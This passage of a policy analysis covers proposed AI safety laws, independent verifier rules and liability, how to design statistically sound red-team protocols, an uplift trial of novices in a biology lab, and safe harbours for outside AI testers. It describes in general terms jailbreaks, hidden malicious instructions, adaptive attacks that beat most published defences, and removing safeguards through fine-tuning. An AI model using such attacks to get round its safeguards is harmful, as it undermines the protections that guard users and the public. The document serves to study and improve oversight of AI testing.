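The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when a developer must take corrective action. Those rules would determine how binding an IVO's recommendations are, because the bill itself doesn't directly require the developer to adopt them. A developer that failed to hire an IVO, withheld access or missed a report could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

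An IVO would have seven days to file a supplementary report if it decided that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid or that its recommended fixes were no longer adequate. The decision could follow a change to the model, a newly discovered capability or any other new information.

If the IVO determined that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days and then by renewable orders of up to 90 days.

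The 72 hours would start when the IVO makes its determination, not when a test first gives an alarming result. An IVO needs time to rule out a faulty test, but a slow or nervous one could delay its determination for weeks. A drafter could guard against this by also requiring a preliminary warning within a fixed time of the first credible result.

### Whether compliance would protect the developer

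The FRONTIER Act contains no safe harbour for developers. A developer could hire an IVO, adopt every recommendation, receive a favourable report and still be liable if its model caused harm. It could use the report as evidence that it had been careful, as in California, but the bill gives the report no special weight.

The bill would override some state laws by barring states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. This would probably block the Illinois audits. It would also threaten a Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluations every four months, which Anthropic supports and OpenAI and Google oppose, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. States could still enforce generally applicable laws, which should include ordinary negligence and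 product liability. Developers would be exempt from the state audit rules whether or not they complied with the federal ones, so this exemption is not a safe harbour either.

Under the federal bill, a licensed IVO would be "immune from suit and liability" for losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The claimant could not obtain documents from the IVO until the court had ruled on any motion to dismiss. An IVO that followed its legal duties and official guidance could not, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct.

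Some protection makes sense, because a verifier that earns a few million dollars a year could not pay for a billion-dollar catastrophe and might not enter the market if it were liable for one. But this immunity goes further than that argument requires. If an IVO deliberately hid a flaw that led to $5 billion of property damage and no injuries, nobody could sue it for the loss. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations but sets no fine for it, so the main sanction would be the loss of a licence. A cap on damages for honest mistakes, with full liability for deliberate wrongdoing, would still protect careful verifiers.

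Congress does not appear to have passed the FRONTIER Act by early December 2026. In September, PYMNTS reported that states were pursuing their own rules as federal legislation slowed.

### Choosing and paying the verifier

Developers that can choose their verifier have an incentive to choose a lenient one. If five IVOs each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly clearing a particular hazardous model, a developer that could try all five and keep the best result would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of obtaining a clearance.

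The FRONTIER Act would make it difficult for developers to shop for a lenient IVO because the Under Secretary receives every assessment report, including unfavourable ones. But developers would also have to publish summaries of their reports, and other developers could learn from these which IVOs were strict. The bill does not limit how often a developer may change its IVO or require the developer to explain the change. A regulator could assign IVOs itself, or at least interview the old IVO before a developer replaced it.

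SB 813 lets an IVO accept reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for compliance auditors, but leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. These rules prevent bonuses for favourable reports, but an IVO could still favour a developer in the hope of being hired again. If six developers shared three IVOs equally, each IVO would have only two clients, and offending one could cost it half its income.

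Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June that would also require developers to use external evaluators. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending, Quartz (2026) reports. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. The framework would also have evaluators publish their own reviews of a developer's risk report, with few restrictions beyond confidentiality. Pooled funding is the better solution to verifiers' dependence on repeat business, because a verifier that angers one developer keeps its income.

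Verifiers also have to stay independent while having close access to the company. Anthropic says it is giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access like that of its own employees. Such a team can discover things that an outsider with a list of documents would miss. But it may also come to share the company's assumptions, so a regulator might want to rotate the people even if the organisation stays the same.

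### Too few verifiers

Verifiers can compete only if several are qualified. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive standards and enough resources for complex audits. The Assembly committee treated this as a reason to build a framework for auditors. Both sides could be right, since few organisations will invest in becoming auditors until a law creates demand for them.

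The FRONTIER Act would delay the duty to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity to accept work. Developers would not have to hire an IVO before one was available, but licensing a single small IVO would start the one-year period for every very large developer. Those developers might then have to queue for an IVO that had no competitors and that the Under Secretary would be reluctant to punish. The duty should begin only when licensed IVOs have enough capacity for all the developers that need them. The annual market report that the bill requires from the Comptroller General could supply that information.

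An IVO could also subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, but would remain responsible for the whole assessment. This would help small organisations that understand, say, biological risks but could not run a full assessment. The subcontractors would have to follow the same rules on independence and confidentiality.

### Approvals that outlive the model

Developers change their models much more often than a certifier can repeat a full assessment. SB 813's original defence required the model to have a valid certificate when the injury happened. The certifying body decided how long its certificates lasted and which updates required a new one. A developer might have obtained a certificate in January, given the model new tools in March and been sued over an injury that happened in June. If the certifier had not listed new tools as a reason for renewal, the January certificate would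 still have protected the developer, although nobody had tested the model with those tools.

The signed law reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. A court can give an old audit little weight, whereas it would have had to accept a valid certificate as a defence. The FRONTIER Act's supplementary reports are a better safeguard against outdated findings, provided the IVO learns of each important change.

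If legislators offer protection, they should limit it to the exact version of the system tested, including its tools, safeguards and settings. The developer should have to keep a copy of that version and show that it was the one involved in the harm. For minor updates, the certifier could run a short set of tests and extend the protection if the results had not materially changed.

### Whether to offer developers protection

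The best argument for a safe harbour is that it brings developers into a voluntary scheme. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, argued that the bill combined lower legal risk with business incentives. A developer facing $10 million in expected liability would pay $2 million for a certificate that removed most of it. If the $2 million audit only improved its chances in court enough to save $1 million, the developer would lose money. It might still want an audit to reassure customers or insurers, but TechNet's complaint about unclear incentives was reasonable.

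Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that compliance should not give developers immunity. Under a full safe harbour, an injured person could lose a good claim because of a mistake by a verifier that the developer chose and paid. If the verifier were also immune, as under the FRONTIER Act, that person might have nobody to sue except a criminal with no money. The developer would also have less reason to investigate problems that the verifier had missed.

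The argument for protection depends on the scheme being voluntary. Congress does not need to reward developers for hiring an IVO if it can fine them for not doing so, so the FRONTIER Act offers them no protection. A state that can only pass a voluntary scheme could offer a presumption of reasonable care that the claimant must disprove. This would protect developers more than SB 813's second version but still let a claimant with strong evidence win. The presumption should cover only the hazards and the model version that the IVO tested, and a developer that withheld relevant information from the IVO should lose it.

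## Writing a red-team protocol that can support a legal claim

A verifier, regulator or judge who decides whether a developer deserves protection will usually be reading about tests that other people ran, perhaps years earlier. The red-team protocol, the testers' written procedure, therefore has to state what the developer claimed and which results would have disproved it. SB 1047 would have made developers write down their tests and passing results in advance, but it left most of the design to them. The steps are easiest to settle in order because each one narrows the choices in the next.

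### The claim, the harm and the attacker

A safety claim is testable only if it specifies a harm, an attacker and a limit, so the claim that a model is "safe" is not testable. A developer could make a testable claim that its model, with safeguards on, gives someone with a biology degree usable help towards a biological weapon on fewer than 1% of attempts.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of a voluntary guide, recommends writing a "threat profile" for each danger before training. The profile identifies the attacker, the harm, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, and which of those tasks the model could help with. For chemical and biological weapons, NIST suggests three kinds of non-state attacker: a lone person or small group with little expertise, an individual with advanced scientific training, and an organised violent group with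 some funding.

Novices are the most numerous and have the most to learn from a model, and a developer can easily recruit people like them as testers. Trained scientists are rarer but start much closer to success, so a little help may matter more. Results for one group are weak evidence about the other. If the statute doesn't specify which kind of attacker to test for, developers have an incentive to choose the weakest plausible one.

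Testers can't build a real weapon, so they need a harmless substitute task. NIST recommends a substitute at least as easy as causing the real harm, because testers who fail at an easier task would probably have failed at the real one too. Failing at a harder task wouldn't show this. But a harmless model may pass an easy test and look dangerous, so NIST recommends starting with cheap, easy tests and moving to expensive, realistic ones only if the first results are worrying or unclear.

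The claim also needs a baseline for what the attacker could do without the model. Internet search is a stable choice. Comparing the model with other AI models better measures the help it adds on the day of release, but that baseline rises with each new model released, as it would have under SB 1047's June text.

### The model version and its safeguards

The protocol should identify the exact version of the model and its harness, the software that sets the model's tools, memory, time and number of tries during a test. It should also list the hidden instructions, filters and account monitoring that users will face.

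The claim determines whether testers should turn the safeguards off or on, but NIST suggests considering both tests, plus one of the finished product. Running both costs more, but it shows how much the result depends on the safeguards. If testers succeed on 40% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, one new way around the safeguards would expose a very capable model. If the figures are 1% and 0.5%, a failure of the safeguards matters much less. For a model whose weights anyone can download, the test without safeguards is the relevant one, because users can remove the safeguards.

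Another choice is which version to test. Testing an early version leaves time to fix problems, but the released version will differ slightly. A reasonable compromise is to run the full test on a late version and a short confirmation test on the final one, provided the protocol specifies how large a difference between the two would require repeating the full test.

### Testers, tools and time

A company's own staff know the model well and can start early, but outsiders have less reason to hope that the test finds nothing. NIST recommends choosing testers for their expertise, independence and variety of perspectives, and giving them incentives to succeed. A bonus for each confirmed success is a simple incentive. NIST also recommends that developers consider waiving their terms of service for testers, and that they give testers at least as much information about the model as an attacker would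 have.

Testers will nearly always have less time than a determined attacker. Six people working for 40 hours each have 240 hours, while one attacker working full-time for six months has about 1,000. NIST suggests compensating by giving testers more access to the model or by splitting a long task into parts. The protocol should record these measures, and the developer should allow for any remaining gap when interpreting the results.

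The protocol needs a separate entry for the elicitation budget, covering staff hours, computing power, tools, and whether testers may train the model further. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network for AI evaluation whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, explains that too little elicitation effort can hide a model's abilities, while tuning a method too closely to the test questions can make the model look better than it is. A sensible protocol therefore lets testers refine their methods on practice tasks, then freezes the methods before the scored attempts begin. The network recommends recording each refinement, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

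Testers must also choose between giving every model the same prompts and finding the best prompts for each. Identical prompts make models easy to compare. But a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another, so a developer claiming that its model lacks an ability should use the best prompts its testers can find.

### Attempts and scoring

The protocol should define an attempt, because otherwise a developer could count a 50-message conversation as 50 attempts. One workable definition is a fresh start with a fixed limit on time and computation. The protocol should also specify how to count refusals, crashes and abandoned attempts.

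Tasks with a known answer or a visible result, such as whether a program gained access to a test computer, are easy to score and leave little room for dispute. Answers to open-ended requests need an expert to mark them against a written scheme, which gives more realistic results but introduces judgement. An AI grader can mark far more answers than an expert, but NAAIMES recommends checking it against human judgements on a representative sample. Graders, human or AI, should not be told which model or safeguard setting produced the answer.

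Grading errors affect the final claim. If 300 attempts produce no recorded success but the grader misses one real success in five, the upper bound on the true success rate rises from about 1% to about 1.2%.

### What 300 failures can prove

If testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the success rate could be zero or merely low. The usual way to express the uncertainty is to find the rate *p* at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

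(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099.

This gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% per attempt. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

Even if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table shows how many failed attempts a developer would need to support a stronger claim.

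| Attempts, all of them failures | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of success within 100 tries at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | More than 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 5,841 | 0.05% | 5% |

To claim with 95% confidence that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, a developer therefore needs nearly 6,000 failed attempts. Automated tests can reach that number, but expert testers working by hand usually can't.

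Even these figures are too optimistic, because real attempts are not independent. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of 30 approaches, each repeated ten times. If an approach either always works on this model or never does, the repeats add nothing. The team has really made 30 attempts, and the upper bound is 9.5%. When repeats are only partly alike, a standard approximation is

effective attempts = total attempts ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*),

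where *m* is the number of repeats per approach and *r* runs from 0 for independent repeats to 1 for identical ones. With ten repeats and *r* = 0.5, the 300 attempts are worth about 55, and the bound is about 5%. A team that records no successes can't estimate *r* from its own data, since every approach looks the same when they all fail. It has to assume a value or take one from earlier tests.

Some benchmark questions are much harder than others. In its report AI 800-3, NIST used results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks to show how a statistical model can separate the sources of variation and estimate each question's difficulty. Red teams could analyse their approaches in the same way if some of their attempts succeeded.

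No formula corrects for an approach that nobody on the team thought of. Testers with the same training tend to miss the same things, so 30 approaches from testers with varied training are usually more useful than 300 attempts from one small group.

Attackers also learn from failed attempts, so the hundredth may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Once somebody publishes a method that works, the success rate for everyone who copies it could jump from below 1% to near certainty. Developers can adapt too, by closing the accounts of people who keep trying or by fixing a weakness soon after its discovery. A bound from a red-team exercise therefore describes what particular testers could do to one version of a model in the time they had, and a developer overclaims by presenting it as the probability of real misuse.

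### The decision rule and the safety margin

The decision rule turns the results into a pass or a fail. For a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, one confirmed success at the full task should be a fail. A test of safeguards can still be a pass if a small share of attacks succeed, particularly if the developer would detect most attackers before they succeeded.

A rule that passes any model with no recorded successes rewards small tests. A developer could pass after thirty failed attempts, even though that result is compatible with a success rate of 9%. Requiring the upper bound on the success rate to be below a stated limit is better because it gives the developer a reason to run more attempts. For a limit of 1%, the developer could plan 299 independent attempts and allow no successes, or plan 473 and allow one. The larger test takes more work but doesn't fail a good model because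 of a single rare success.

The developer must choose between these plans before it starts. If it plans 299 attempts but extends the test to 473 whenever it sees one success, a model with a true success rate of exactly 1% would pass nearly 8% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

The safety margin is the gap between the result the protocol requires and the risk the law tolerates. NIST suggests a larger margin where the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain, and points out that attackers will keep learning after release. A fixed margin, such as requiring a test result three times better than the legal limit, is easy to check but arbitrary. A developer could instead base the margin on results from earlier red teams. If those teams found three times as many successful attacks when they had twice as long, that would justify a threefold margin for a team with half an attacker's time.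 This is harder for an outsider to check, so the protocol should include the earlier data.

### Deviations and retests

Few tests go exactly to plan. Testers fall ill, software crashes, and a marking scheme turns out to reject correct answers. A protocol that allows recorded changes is more practical than one that forbids all changes, provided a reader can tell whether the developer made them to improve the result. A ban is simpler to police, but it forces testers to finish a test they know is faulty.

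The developer should file a dated copy of the protocol with the regulator or a neutral registry before testing starts. For each change, the developer should record the date, the reason, who approved it, and whether that person had seen any results. If a change could affect the decision, the developer should report the outcome under both the old and the new rules.

The protocol also has to specify when its result expires. A fixed date is easy to enforce but may come months after an important change. The protocol can instead require retesting after further training, new tools, weaker safeguards, a newly published way to bypass them, or better elicitation methods. This responds to changes sooner, but the developer then judges whether a change is large enough to matter. Using both a fixed date and these triggers covers most cases.

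Retesting tempts developers to keep only the best result. If a developer tests ten versions of a model, each with a true attack success rate of 1%, and the results are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one version will show 300 failed attacks in a row. The developer should give the regulator every result, including those from versions it decided not to release.

### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

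An uplift study is the most direct way to learn whether a model helps people do something difficult. Researchers give the model to some participants and compare their results with those of participants who don't have it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* as the largest and longest uplift study in a physical laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board but no authority over the design.

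The trial ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants received four hours of training in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests.

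Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, which together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. Participants received an objective for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

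The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial found no significant difference.

Other results were more favourable to the models. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. On cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days earlier. They also got further through the procedures, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers later added an analysis combining all five tasks, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range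 was 0.74 to 2.62, so this could also be chance.

The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants who used AI more did not do better on cell culture, the task with enough successes to check this.

Hong and colleagues also show how to handle deviations from a protocol. On the second day, they relaxed the pipetting standard that participants had to meet before moving on to later tasks, because so few were meeting it. After the trial, they cut the required virus yield to a fifth of the original, because the limited materials they had supplied made the original yield unrealistic. They also replaced their planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They reported all three changes, and made the last two before learning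 which participants belonged to which group. A reader can disagree with the new yield threshold, but has no reason to suspect that they chose it to favour one group.

### What the null result supports

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no important help. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

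If a law treated a model as hazardous when it at least doubled a novice's chance of success, whichever side had the burden of proof would lose on this evidence. A regulator couldn't prove the hazard because the AI group did slightly worse, and a developer couldn't rule it out because the confidence interval extends to 2.62.

The result would change if the legal test were instead whether the model raised novices' success rate by at least 20 percentage points. A standard calculation from the published counts puts the upper limit on that increase at about seven points, so the developer could meet its burden. Legislators who use "uplift" therefore need to specify whether they mean a ratio or a difference. A ratio can be alarming even when almost nobody succeeds with or without the model, while a difference can hide a large relative increase in a rare but catastrophic ability.

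The evidence does not transfer easily to later models. The newest models in the trial came out in August 2025, after most of the sessions had ended. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors in sequence analysis, which was one of the main obstacles for their participants. Users are also becoming more skilled, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also did not test trained scientists, or people who had to obtain materials and set up a laboratory themselves. A developer that cites the trial to support a 2026 model would need to show that the model gives novices no more help than the tested models did, and a new trial might be the only convincing way to do that.

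A trial like this takes months, so developers can't run one before every release. A regulator could reserve it for models that do well on cheaper tests, and require enough participants to detect the smallest increase that matters legally. The number needed depends on how many people succeed without AI, so a pilot study is worth the delay.

### What current guidance covers

NIST's 2025 draft is the most useful official guide for a red team. It asks developers to document the goal of each exercise and the testers' expertise, resources, access and time. But its red-teaming recommendations don't set a minimum number of testers, hours or attempts, or an acceptable success rate. A statute that only required developers to follow the draft would let them choose all of these.

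Later guidance has concentrated on automated tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced a draft four-stage method for designing assessments of almost any AI system. The method can help developers plan an assessment, but it is too broad to serve as a pass-or-fail standard.

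The NAAIMES guide builds on NIST's benchmark draft and gives outside evaluators more advice on elicitation. It also refers them to the UK AI Security Institute's work on marking schemes for long scientific tasks. But it expressly excludes red-teaming of safeguards, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, so following it does not give a developer a protocol for testing its safeguards.

Outsiders often can't tell from a company's report whether its tests were any good, a separate problem that reporting standards address. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria in six categories for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, with examples of excellent reporting. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied these criteria to three company reports that predated the standard. Such a checklist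 can reveal that a developer's report omits its elicitation methods, but a legislator would still have to set minimum requirements for the test itself.

### How far company frameworks meet the guidance

Most large developers have published a safety framework, a policy on how they will identify and manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

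The criteria are deliberately demanding. The scores measure written commitments rather than testing, and a company may test more carefully than its framework promises or break its promises. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, which came third. They also scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The scores are most useful for showing which parts of a protocol companies had left vague.

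The decision rule was one of the vaguest parts of the frameworks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most frameworks also used phrases like "may consider" for important actions such as pausing development. An outsider can't show that a company broke a rule this vague, so it would be of little use in a legal claim.

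A developer could also change its commitments after seeing the results. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills. The company may have had good reasons for the change. But if a law had protected xAI for following its own framework, that protection would have depended on a version without the thresholds its model had exceeded.

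None of the companies clearly committed to using red-team findings to update its account of how harm could happen, and all of them scored 10% or less on this. If a red team found an unexpected route to harm, the company might therefore block that route without adding it to the next protocol.

Companies could improve on some of this by copying one another's best commitments. A framework that matched the highest score on each criterion would reach 51% overall and 75% on governance, which includes who makes decisions and who audits them. It would reach only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes risk limits and thresholds. Legislators who want a firm decision rule therefore can't just adopt the best one in the industry. They will have to write much of the rule themselves or appoint someone to do so.

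## Publishing the protocol and protecting outside testers

If a developer publishes its red-team protocol, other teams can repeat the test to see whether they get the same result, readers can compare how thoroughly developers tested their models, and outsiders can find mistakes. Under SB 1047, a developer could have lost its exemption by overlooking a weakness in its testing that certain other organisations had already identified. A rule like that works best when protocols are public, because those organisations are unlikely to find flaws in a procedure they haven't seen.

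Publishing the protocol has two drawbacks. A developer can train its next model to refuse the published attacks, which improves the score without making the model much safer. Some details would also help criminals, such as an attack prompt that still works or a marking scheme that explains what a correct answer about a nerve agent contains.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

How much the first drawback matters depends on the kind of attack. Testers write fixed attacks in advance and use them unchanged on every model, while adaptive attackers study a model's defences and keep changing their approach until something works. Fixed attacks are cheap and make models easy to compare, but a model that resists them may still be easy to break.

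*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and against malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads. The designers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When the researchers tuned their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers had more skill and computing power than most criminals, so the 90% figure does not predict how often everyday misuse would succeed. But a developer that claims its safeguards would stop a determined attacker cannot support that claim with the kind of test the designers used.

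Developers can publish old attacks and use them as a minimum check. A model that fails has a known weakness, while one that passes still needs testing against new attacks by people who know how its safeguards work. A second team can't repeat this kind of adaptive test exactly, because it will have different ideas. But it can work with the same hours, skills and access, and if it succeeds where the first team failed, the first result depended heavily on who did the testing.

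### What to publish and what to withhold

A developer can publish most of a protocol without giving attackers much help. The table suggests a division.

| Part of the protocol | Publish | Give only to a regulator or verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The harm, the type of attacker and the limit claimed | The detailed steps towards the harm |
| Attacker's resources | Testers' numbers, skills, hours, tools and access | Testers' names, if publicity would put them at risk |
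| Method | Model version, safeguards in use, general kinds of attack, definition of an attempt | How the safeguards work in detail, and any unfixed way around them |
| Prompts | Harmless examples, and attacks that no longer work | The full set |
| Scoring | The pass mark, the graders' expertise and how often they agreed | Marking schemes that contain dangerous technical answers |
| Raw results | Attempts, successes, refusals and crashes for each kind of attack | Full transcripts |
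| Deviations | Each change, its date and reason, and whether the person approving it had seen results | Details that would reveal an unfixed weakness |

A reader can use the published parts to recalculate the upper bound on the success rate, allow for repeated attempts and judge whether the testers had enough time. The regulator or verifier needs the transcripts to re-grade a sample of them. A developer can't plausibly cite security as a reason for withholding even the number of attempts.

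Prompts are the hardest part to decide on. Academic researchers usually compromise. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which reviewed several of their studies, describes how they add warnings, shorten harmful answers or print only a few examples. Security researchers typically keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days, while the company fixes it. A developer could release its prompts on a similar schedule, which would stop it from keeping them secret indefinitely. The schedule would not suit a model whose weights people have already downloaded, because a fix would not reach their copies.

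Secrecy also makes it possible to swap the prompts after the test. To rule this out, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt file before the test. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so a verifier can later use it to confirm that the file is the original.

### How laws handle redaction

Withholding details from the public is much safer if someone outside the company can still read them. SB 3444 in Illinois had no such safeguard. California's SB 53 is stricter, allowing redactions that protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that other laws require. The developer must describe and justify the redactions, as far as it safely can, and keep the redacted text for five years. An investigator could recover that text later, but the developer does not have to send it to anyone when it publishes.

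The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would add that step by requiring a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the full version. But it would also let developers redact anything to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms". A protocol for testing safeguards is largely about such mechanisms, so a developer could try to withhold most of it from the public. The bill allows redactions to reports by IVOs only as far as "reasonably necessary", and it should apply the same limit to everything else.

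If the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a developer has redacted too much of an IVO's report, the Under Secretary must review the redaction within 30 days. Outside researchers cannot ask for a review. They also could not get the report through a freedom-of-information request, because the bill exempts these reports.

The rules on who can see a full compliance audit report contradict each other. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access only to a redacted version, while the general rule on redactions entitles the Under Secretary to a full copy of anything the developer publishes in redacted form. The auditor sees the unredacted material, but the developer may require the auditor to read it on site and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect working attack prompts from leaks, but they also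 make it harder for the auditor to prove later what it saw. The developer should therefore have to preserve an exact copy of everything it showed the auditor.

### Why outside researchers want protection

Auditors and verifiers work with the developer's permission, but many other people test models after release without being asked and find problems that the invited testers missed. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists dozens of examples, including attacks in languages that are rare in training data and ways to remove a model's safeguards through the developer's own fine-tuning service.

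At the time, the leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of this work. The researchers knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. One artist investigating whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing works lost several accounts and the fees he had paid for them.

Longpre and colleagues say that fear of losing access to models pushes researchers towards less sensitive topics and leads some to share their findings only with close contacts. Many prefer models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 2, because no company can cut off a copy on their own computer. Longpre and colleagues drew this evidence from informal discussions among themselves and their peers, which they call an imperfect sample, partly because it leaves out everyone who was too worried to start such research.

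### The legal and technical safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two promises to people who test their models in good faith. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue them. The company treats their research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and waives any terms of service that would prohibit it. If someone else sues a researcher, the company makes it known that the research was in good faith.

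The technical safe harbour protects the researcher's account. The company promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, and not to restrict research because the findings might hurt its interests. It also offers an independent and timely review of research proposals and hears appeals against suspensions. Researchers need this protection as well as the legal safe harbour, because a company can end a project by closing an account without going to court.

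Both promises would cover any behaviour that the company's usage policy prohibits, including hate speech and dangerous instructions. In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the company's policy covers
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for the agreed period
- avoid disrupting the service, destroying data or harming other users
- stop if they come across other people's data, report it and delete their copies.

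A company can waive only its own claims, so prosecutors could still charge a tester. With image generators, producing certain illegal pictures can be a crime even when done as a test. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but a department can withdraw a policy far more easily than Congress can repeal a law. The policy also may not protect someone testing for racial bias, because that may not count as security research.

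### Who decides what good faith means

Several companies already had safe harbours for traditional security research in 2024, but Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A company with that power can read the findings before deciding whether to protect the researcher. It has the strongest motive to refuse when the findings are most embarrassing, which is also when the researcher most needs protection.

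A court could decide legal claims by comparing what the researcher did with the company's published rules. Courts are too slow for suspended accounts, so Longpre and colleagues suggest two other methods. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they grant. Or the company could decide first and offer a transparent appeal, ideally with independent reviewers.

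Advance approval is better for dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, where an appeal comes too late to undo a mistake, but companies may approve only friendly partners. Appeals are more useful to people without a university's backing, and an appeals process lets a company immediately block an account that appears to be stealing data. A company could reasonably use advance approval for a short list of dangerous topics and appeals for everything else.

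OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, although Longpre and colleagues thought its scope was still ambiguous. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a June 2024 memo by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, reported that several other companies had said they would not change their policies until the government made them. The memo asked Congress to add generative AI to a proposed safe harbour for research on social media. It also called for the Defense Department's bug bounties, which reward people for reporting security flaws in AI models, to cover unsafe behaviour.

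### Could malicious users claim the same protection?

Longpre and colleagues argue that protection depends on what people do, not on what they call themselves, so someone caught asking a model for bomb-making instructions could not qualify just by claiming to be a researcher. Anyone seeking protection would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules, including the duty to report what they found. A criminal who used the instructions or sold the method would fail that test, and the conduct would remain illegal.

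This is a good answer for the legal safe harbour, because a court can examine the evidence before it decides whether the protection applies. It is weaker for the technical one. If a company leaves an account open in case its owner is a researcher, a malicious user may get a dangerous answer long before anyone reviews the case. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that researchers and malicious users are hard to tell apart, which is why they propose advance approval or appeals instead of a general exemption from moderation. For the most serious harms, a company could also require researchers to use harmless substitute tasks, as a good red-team protocol does.

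Publishing the methods used in safety testing can add risk, because many less capable people would rely on them to exploit flaws. Klyman and colleagues claim that testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. That claim is too strong, since only some attackers would find them on their own. Confidential reporting reduces the risk without preventing the research, provided the company cannot delay publication indefinitely.

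### The Copyright Office's decision

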